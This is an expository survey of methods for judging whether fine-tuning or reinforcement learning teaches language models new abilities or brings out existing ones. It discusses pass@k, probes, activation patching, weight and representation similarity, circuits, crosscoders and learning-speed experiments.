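If a base model solves a problem with valid reasoning within a few hundred attempts, training didn't have to create the ability to write that solution. This is good evidence for elicitation in mathematics, where a long valid argument is rarely an accident, but much weaker evidence when answers are short.

Suppose the plural test asks for written answers, and the language forms every plural with "-ka". A model that has never seen the language might try 100 endings, including "-ka", equally often. It would have a 92% chance of producing the right plural at least once in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it would use "-ka" every time. The model could already produce the correct plurals by guessing, but it learned from the rewards that "-ka" was the right ending. A high pass@k score therefore doesn't establish that the base model had already learned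 the rule.

A failure to find the answer is also hard to interpret, because language models give every possible text a probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, even a randomly initialised model would eventually solve every problem. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's capability boundary as everything it could solve with unlimited attempts, but by that standard training could add almost nothing. Li and Liu's "accessible support" avoids this problem by including only the behaviours a model can produce in practice within stated limits on sampling and search.

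The conclusion depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Lu and colleagues claimed new capabilities because the base models failed all 128 attempts at each problem. But a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time, so some of those problems may only have needed more attempts.

Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 because the base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. A comparison at a high temperature would therefore favour the trained model. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely continuations at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs one very unlikely step can then have zero probability, even though unrestricted sampling could produce it.

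Better search can solve some problems that repeated sampling can't practically reach. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, a full attempt succeeds once in ten billion. If a checker can test each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs only about 100 tries at single steps. Li and Liu describe such solutions as lying behind barriers, and argue that tools, search or rewards for intermediate steps can make them reachable where rewards for complete answers would not. Reinforcement learning may eventually take a model well beyond its base in this way, and small studies that reward only final answers can't rule that out.

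Pretraining seems to limit what standard RLVR can achieve, because the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. But the evidence comes from fairly small models and particular training recipes, and does not establish a fixed limit. Experiments with synthetic pretraining, in which researchers know exactly what the model has seen, suggest that what RLVR can achieve depends on how far a task is from the pretraining data.

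## Could the answer already be read from the frozen model?

A base model may fail a question in all 1,000 attempts even though its activations contain the answer. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier, on the frozen model's activations. If the probe does as well as the fine-tuned model, they infer that the information was already there and that fine-tuning only had to connect it to the output.

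### How a linear probe works

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a base model can tell correct plurals from incorrect ones. They show it 2,000 nouns, each with a candidate plural, and record one layer's activations at the end of each pair. They then train a probe to sort these records into correct and incorrect, without changing the model's weights. The usual probe is linear:

probabilities of the labels = softmax(Ah + b)

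Here h is the list of activations, A and b contain the probe's trainable weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels, the probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Evaluators test it on new nouns. They usually repeat this for every layer and use separate data to choose the best layer.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, made the comparison with fine-tuning directly. They pretrained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether each could find the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". The largest model scored 65.8 after full fine-tuning (on F1, which measures overlap with the right words) and 44.7 when its main layers stayed frozen. A randomly initialised copy with the same trainable parts scored 26.1. The share of the improvement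 available without changing the main layers was therefore:

(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47

The share was 0.60 for the smallest model. It was lower for larger models because fine-tuning helped them more, not because their frozen layers contained less information.

The models were frozen except for their token embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text at the input. Griffiths and Musolesi trained these because the questions used a separator that had never served that role in the models' earlier training. Some of the 0.47 may therefore come from better input. The remaining 0.53 isn't necessarily new, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations hold in a more complicated form.

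### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labels, so it raises the same question as fine-tuning. Suppose the base model has never seen the language with the "-ka" plurals. Its activations still reflect how each candidate is spelled, so the probe can learn from its 2,000 labels that the correct ones end in "-ka", and it will then do well on new nouns. The evaluators would credit the model with knowledge that came from the labels.

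Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this problem. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

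| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second can memorise nearly any tag for any word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

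However, measuring selectivity would not reveal the mistake with "-ka". If the evaluators gave each pair of noun and plural a random label, the probe would score about 50% on new nouns because it could not predict their labels. Its selectivity would therefore be high even though the probe itself had learned the plural rule. As with label counts, an invented language with an equally simple rule is a better control.

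The control score also depends on the representation being probed. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy but lower selectivity than its second, perhaps because the first layer makes words easier to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, likewise questions the assumption that such success must come from the probe alone.

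Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a chain of thought will recover the right answer when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. To test for this, the study made controls by shuffling labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than the controls.

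### Why ease of extraction matters

Limiting the probe's power may be the wrong approach. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the right label than the input does. If every sentence produces different activations, which is almost certain, they contain the same amount. A perfect probe would therefore do as well on a randomly initialised network as on a pretrained one.

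For a task such as arithmetic, the claim that "the information is there" is nearly empty, because the text of a sum determines its answer, and so do the activations, even if no part of the model has computed it. But models can differ in how easily a probe extracts the answer, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of that ease.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how easily the labels can be read from a model's activations. The method resembles the one behind EDL, except that Alice and Bob train only a probe on the frozen activations, and Alice sends the labels in blocks, starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the total each time. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, the later blocks take few bits. In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as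 the labels, which takes few bits when a small probe is enough.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to ELMo's part-of-speech tags, using a large probe. On the first layer, accuracy differed modestly, at 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The description lengths differed much more. Real tags took 96 kilobits and random ones 515 with the first version, and 85 and 470 with the second. At the input layer, the probe was less accurate on real tags than on random ones (93.7% against 96.3%), but the real tags still took fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302).

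Description length is a better measure than accuracy because it also reflects how hard the task is to learn. But like EDL, it can be low for a rule as simple as "-ka" even if the base model was never trained on the language.

### Facts that models recognise but never say

Probes are better suited to testing for facts than for rules, because learning who wrote one book doesn't help a probe identify who wrote another. If a probe correctly identifies who wrote books that were not in the probe's training data, that knowledge probably came from the model rather than from the probe's training.

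Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. A linear probe, trained on separate questions, then scored each candidate from the activations for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as:

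K = pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

They also calculated K from the model's outputs, using either the probability of writing the answer or the probability of answering "True" when asked whether it is correct. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There were two right candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma ranked three of the pairs correctly by its probability of writing each answer and five by its probability of answering "True", while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

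Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts, so repeated sampling would have missed this knowledge.

Some of these perfect rankings could be luck. A random ordering of the six Volvo candidates would put both right answers on top one time in 15, although luck would matter much less with hundreds of wrong candidates. Luck doesn't explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

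Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when they added the correct answers that the models had failed to produce. To raise accuracy by the same amount, fine-tuning would have to make the models produce those answers themselves.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. When a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, a probe scored the valid one higher in 96% of pairs. The gap between the model's own scores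 for "yes" and "no" was higher for the valid one in 89%, but the model favoured "yes" so strongly that this gap never changed its answer. Correcting that bias with a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did including four worked examples in the prompt. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions hardly better than the outputs did.

This is a clear case of elicitation with one parameter, but it can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared rankings, which don't change when every score moves by the same amount. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This finding is a more serious challenge to Gekhman and colleagues' results. In *Inside-Out*, the correct answers that the models never produced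 came from a database, so differences in wording might have helped the probe. A text-only classifier run on the same candidates would show how much. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a related control, comparing a probe on the model's own activations with the best probe on other models' activations.

A probe can also fail even when the model has the ability. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid to a model and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On long paths, the probe ranked only 58% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It read the activations before the model had written any steps, so it couldn't detect an answer that the model could only work out in writing. If a fine-tuned model gets its answers by writing out its reasoning, a failed probe is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning taught it the ability.

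### Training only the output layer

A language model's output layer is itself a linear readout, which turns the last activations into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze the rest of two pretrained-only Llama 2 models and trained just this layer. It learned to imitate the next-token probabilities of Meta's chat versions, which had gone through instruction training. Chen and colleagues call whatever this recovers superficial knowledge. On GSM8K, it closed more than half of the gap:

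| Model | Pretrained only (%) | With a prompt of styled examples (%) | With new output layer (%) | Chat version (%) | Gap recovered by output layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62 |

The new output layer also removed toxic answers as completely as the chat training had. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains in reasoning go deeper than the output layer, partly because a gap in maths remained. In one example, a model with a new output layer worked through a bakery bill step by step, as the chat version did, and got all three subtotals right, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694.

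Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure adaptation by the length of the shortest program, see no reason why superficial knowledge must be linearly encoded. On Olmo3-7B, other methods reached higher GSM8K scores with shorter programs than training only the output layer did. Unlike a new output layer, a prompt or a small update to the earlier layers can change what those layers compute.

The objection seems right. On average, 42% of the gain was not recovered, and that part may be reasoning that the chat training taught, or an existing ability that a linear layer can't read from the last activations. The recovered 58% can't be counted purely as elicitation either, because the output layer has a weight for every combination of activation and token and could have learned some of what it imitated.

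### Does the model use the information?

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test whether the information has an effect by intervening on the activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, save some of its activations, and copy them into a run on another input. If the answer shifts toward the first input's answer, those activations affect it.

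*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with patching in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that, in language models, disturbing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

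Elicitation requires a model to have something it doesn't show, so unused information is consistent with it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on questions with six candidate answers as pretraining progressed. The model's total errors fell, but the number in which a probe found the right answer while the model gave it less than a one-in-six probability rose from 64 to 147. Pretraining can apparently add information faster than the model learns to express it, which would leave more for fine-tuning to bring out.

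Interventions help show how much fine-tuning still has to change. If patching in the right value makes the base model answer correctly, the later layers can already use that value. If nothing changes, fine-tuning may have to build the connection, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could partly distinguish three kinds of medical error, but adding a fixed vector to the activations did not correct the errors. Two quite different directions in the activations classified the errors about equally well, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which direction to change.

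### Probes before and after fine-tuning

Evaluators can also probe the model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only connected existing information to the output, the probe's accuracy should stay about the same while the model's score rises. If the probe's accuracy also rises, fine-tuning made the information easier to extract, either by teaching the model to compute something new or by rearranging what it already computed.

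*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) made this comparison with models of brain-wave recordings. Probe accuracy was similar before and after fine-tuning in the early layers but tended to diverge in the middle and later ones. In those models, at least, fine-tuning changed more than the final readout.

Comparing the frozen and fine-tuned models requires a new probe for the fine-tuned one. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on a model with its original prompt had an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.83. When the prompt was adapted by training, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the same model. Padding the original prompt to the same length lowered the probe's score similarly, so the drop does not show that the information was lost.

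But a new probe could also learn the task from its labels. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which studies fine-tuning that suppresses rules a model has learned, avoids this problem by training its probe only on examples of rules the model kept and testing it on the suppressed ones. The probe can succeed only if the suppressed rules are still intact inside the model, in the same form as the others. Evaluators could adapt this to the plural test by training the probe on regular nouns and testing it on irregular ones. Labels for regular nouns can't teach irregular plurals, so a probe that recognised them would almost certainly be drawing on what the base model had learned.

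## How much did the model change inside?

Evaluators use a probe to test for information they have chosen in advance. They can also compare the whole model before and after fine-tuning. A small change would suggest that fine-tuning brought out an existing ability, because teaching a new one should require a larger change. But it is hard to decide what counts as a large change.

### Distance between weights

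The simplest measure is the relative weight distance:

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned model's weights, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squares. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) examines a multilingual decision model in which ‖θ₀‖ was 1,427.2 and fine-tuning moved the weights by ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ = 6.34, a relative distance of 0.44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that 200 steps of reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model changed its main layers by only about 0.1%.

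Weight distance doesn't measure how much a model's behavior changed. If someone shuffles the neurons inside one layer and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. But if the weights are roughly independent and average zero, the relative distance for that layer is about 141%, more than 1,000 times the change in that reinforcement learning run. A small weight change can also alter a model's answers. A rank-one edit to a single matrix was enough to make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

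Weight distance may not track other kinds of internal change. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared six pairs of models before and after training for reasoning. It gave each layer a position based on how similar its activations were to those in the rest of the model. How far a layer's position moved was almost uncorrelated with how much its weights changed (the median correlation was −0.014 across twelve comparisons).

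### Similarity between activations

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations instead of weights. Evaluators give both models the same inputs and record one layer's activations in two tables, X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned one, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

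The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high when inputs that produced similar activations in the base model still do so after fine-tuning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced the measure for comparing neural networks. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the result, which solves the shuffling problem. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change it either.

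CKA ignores rotations, so it can miss changes that affect the model's output. If fine-tuning rotated one layer's activations and left the next layer alone, CKA for the rotated layer would be 1, but the model's answers could become nonsense because the next layer depends on particular directions.

CKA also depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has 100 independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning preserves the first direction and replaces the other 99 with something unrelated, CKA is still 0.99. If it replaces only the first, CKA drops to 0.01, even if the model never uses that direction. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains why outliers affect CKA so strongly and shows that it is often easy to change CKA's value without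 substantially changing what a model does.

Too few inputs can make any two models look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard CKA similarity score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when neurons far outnumber inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 100 inputs, two sets of random numbers would score about 0.98. A debiased formula corrects this but still gives the most weight to high-variance directions.

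In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used similarity measures of this sort on BERT, an early language model from Google. They also used probes and experiments that removed the effect of fine-tuning on particular layers. They found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers and did not erase what BERT had encoded about language. Learning to mark the grammatical links between words changed most of the model, while learning to answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another changed much less of it.

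BERT may already have known grammar and needed a lot of rearranging to express it, because marking grammatical links requires an unusual kind of output. So the amount of change doesn't establish that fine-tuning taught BERT grammar but only elicited the other two skills.

### How many weights changed?

Another approach is to count the weights that changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and related methods. Those methods left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. This seems to support the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already has, while SFT teaches it new ones.

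The figures depend heavily on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) checked whether each weight's stored 16-bit value had changed, and *What Broke & Why* counted only changes larger than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix. The three studies also used different models.

| A weight counts as changed if | Unchanged after reinforcement learning (%) | Unchanged after SFT (%) |
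|---|---|---|
| it moved by more than 0.00001 | 68.5–96 | 6–15 |
| its stored 16-bit value is different | 36–92 | 0.6–18.8 |
| it moved by more than 1% of the matrix's standard deviation | 100 | – |

Much of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.00008. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of around 0.000003, so the weight might need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. SFT usually takes larger steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms that the sparsity appears when training software converts the weights to 16 bits.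 In one run, only 0.6% of the converted weights differed from one version to the next, although the 32-bit update was not sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute sparse updates to training on text close to what the model already writes, which requires less change. They found sparse updates even in SFT when the model trained on its own answers, filtered for quality. If they are right, sparsity would be some evidence of elicitation, because it would indicate that the model could already produce the answers. Running SFT on a stronger model's solutions, at the low learning rate used in reinforcement learning, would help separate the two explanations. If the update were as sparse as in reinforcement learning, step size would be the better explanation.

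Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. Over 90% of the resulting weights matched those from the original run, and the model trained on maths scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% in the original run. The frozen weights evidently did not need to change. But even 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, more than 100 times as many as a rank-1 LoRA trains, so the unfrozen weights had plenty of capacity to learn a new ability.

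### New directions in the weights

Evaluators might look for new structure instead of measuring the size of the change. They can use singular value decomposition, as TinyLoRA does, to rank the directions in which a layer acts. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it differs from every direction in the base matrix:

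cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε for every i

Here yⱼ is the fine-tuned direction, xᵢ runs through the base model's directions, and ε is a chosen threshold. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" compares the two methods on Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and maths, and on RoBERTa models trained for the study on six classification tasks. It looks for intruder dimensions, which are strong directions in a fine-tuned weight matrix that are unlike any in the original. Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning almost none. In the Llama models, they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 in the model trained on maths.

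The new directions in the weights are much more likely to reflect the training method than new abilities. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy with RoBERTa, yet if new directions meant new abilities, LoRA would have taught the model the same tasks that full fine-tuning only elicited. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the directions down after training, the models got much better at predicting their original pretraining text and lost very little on the new task, so these directions, the most obviously new part of the weights, had mainly caused forgetting.

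### An old circuit that works better

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. If the fine-tuned model uses the same circuit as the base model, that is more direct evidence of elicitation than a small distance between the two models, because it concerns how the model produces its answers.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on a simple task. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then must name the object in one of them. They first searched Llama-7B, which had only been pretrained, for the attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) that most affected its answer, and found a circuit of 72 heads. Some locate the right object in the text and pass on its position, and others use that position to retrieve the object's name.

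They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model (%) | The 72 heads alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads scored about zero, so the original circuit clearly survived fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues stress that it recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's score. But the arithmetic models' score rose by 16 points, and the original circuit accounts for only six or seven of those, about 40%. Both arithmetic models had circuits of 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The additional heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones.

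To find out which step had improved, they copied the outputs of particular heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' level, but this is weaker evidence because those outputs already contain the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. This is better evidence because Llama-7B still had to fetch the name itself, and it could do so more often when the position signal was clearer.

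The base model could already do the task far more often than the 14% expected by chance, and arithmetic training made the same method more reliable. That fits elicitation, but improving a weak skill by adding dozens of heads could also count as teaching. The choice depends on whether "having an ability" means having the method or using it reliably.

### Features that look new

Finding a circuit for every task would take a great deal of work. Model diffing is the broader search for internal features or circuits that differ between two models. It often relies on a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept, such as a request for a summary, and only a few are active at a time. The crosscoder has a separate direction for each feature in each model, so the lengths of those directions show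 how much each model appears to use the feature:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d₁‖ − ‖d₀‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₀‖))

Here d₀ is the feature's direction in the base model and d₁ is its direction in the fine-tuned model. Researchers label a feature base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new to the fine-tuned model if Δ is above 0.9.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of the thousands of features that looked new in early crosscoders were already in the base model. The paper compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and traced the problem to a training penalty on the length of each direction. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking its base direction to zero, so the feature looks new. The crosscoder can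 also use a different feature in each model for one shared concept, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and added another.

To catch both errors, they measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features the original method had labelled new failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, which largely solved the problem.

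Minder and colleagues also checked whether the new features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those the chat model normally produces. With the improved crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that most affected the predictions.

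Even the corrected labels don't show that fine-tuning taught the model anything. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs, and that difference is close to the one between teaching and elicitation. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so many may reflect the chat format more than new abilities.

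*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more careful way to tell where a feature came from. Researchers train a dictionary on the base model, then continue training copies of the dictionary on different combinations of model and data. If a feature appears when the base model reads the fine-tuning data, the text alone can explain it. If it appears only when the fine-tuned model reads that data, fine-tuning probably introduced it. This helps avoid mistaking an effect of the new text for a change in the model, but a feature the base model already had could still look new if fine-tuning only changed what triggers it.

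### Tic-Tac-Toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) tracked internal changes in three instruction-tuned models as they used reinforcement learning to train them to choose the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe, a game small enough to analyse completely. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they chose the best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format. After training, they chose it 27% to 76% of the time, so learning the format can't explain most of the gain.

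The middle layers of the best model changed considerably. In a map of features from layer 12, boards separated mainly by whose turn it was. After training, they separated mainly by how far the game had progressed, and a statistic measuring this rose from 274 to 2,330. Probes on the raw activations could already read both properties perfectly before training, so training made existing information more prominent. Probes for symmetry and for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, were less accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with training.

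The model settled on its move at a different layer from the one that changed most, so an evaluator who looked only for the largest change would have studied the wrong layer. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. When they copied at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

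Nagar and Tan conclude that the model relied more on information in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts. The probes support this for the concepts they tested. But they could have missed anything the model learned to work out in writing, as could the probe in the ant experiment.

### Removing or transplanting the change

Measures of internal change can show evaluators where to look, but only an intervention can establish which change produced the gain. Evaluators can test whether a change is necessary by restoring the base model's weights in one layer at a time and seeing when the score falls. They can test whether it is enough by copying the fine-tuned weights or activations into the base model and seeing when the score rises.

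Interventions need controls because they can change behaviour by accident. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), just replacing a trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised its tool-use score from 19% to 50.1% on average. If someone had also edited a feature during reconstruction and compared the result with the untouched model, they could have wrongly credited the edit with this gain.

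A change can pass both tests whether it taught the model something or only brought something out. Undoing the Eiffel Tower edit removes the false fact, and applying the edit to another copy of the base model inserts the fact there. A change that only switched on knowledge the model already had would pass in the same way.

Evaluators can also replace the change made by fine-tuning with one too simple to contain the answers. They could average the difference between the two models' activations over many training questions, then add that single vector to the base model's activations on every new question. If this recovers most of the gain, the base model must have supplied whatever differs from one answer to the next. A single vector could not supply 500 unrelated facts, though it might still teach a model a simple rule, such as putting "-ka" on the end of every noun.

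## Were some examples learned faster because they were already known?

Fine-tuning data usually mix information the base model already has with information that is new to it, so a single run can both elicit and teach. Evaluators can sort the examples into these two groups before training, then compare how quickly the model learns to answer each group. If it learns the familiar examples much sooner than the new ones, an early gain probably came from elicitation. The test works best with isolated facts, because learning one rarely helps with another.

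### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed a version that several later studies reused. They worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and asked it twelve kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind. They recorded the model's most probable answer to each prompt and sampled 16 more, which made 170 answers in all. They then put the question into one of four categories:

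| Category | Ten most probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all right | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | some right | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | none right | at least one right | What is Scott McGrew's job? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none right | none right | Where is Benedict? (Hubbard County) |

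Next, they built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 examples, with shares of unknown facts ranging from none to all. Within each set, every kind of question had the same share of unknown facts, so the unknown examples were not just the harder kinds. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which time it answered every training question correctly.

Accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues show this difference in learning curves and don't give a single ratio. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

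The difference in speed partly follows from how the categories are defined. A fact counts as highly known if the model already gets it right whenever it sees a few solved examples, so the model has little left to learn except how to answer without them. Learning speed is more informative when the base model gets a question wrong, because fast learning might then reveal knowledge that prompting missed.

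### Other reasons for slow learning

A model may fit an example slowly because the label is hard to predict, even if it already knows the fact. Several American towns are named Benedict, and someone who knew all of them could still answer with a state instead of a county. The label "Hubbard County" is also a rare phrase, so it starts with a low probability and may need more updates than "Texas" would.

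Optimiser settings also affect how fast examples are learned, but they are less likely to change which group is learned first. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiments with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and reached the same conclusions.

How quickly a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of the training data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, so every fact was new to them. The models quickly learned how common each answer was, then plateaued, doing no better than a model that knows nothing about particular people. They began to learn who had studied or worked where only after this plateau. Its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

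Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention, as the models were still learning to look back at a person's name when predicting a detail about them. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this stage, the plateau disappeared. A model can therefore learn equally new facts at very different speeds, depending on whether it has already learned how to recall facts of that kind.

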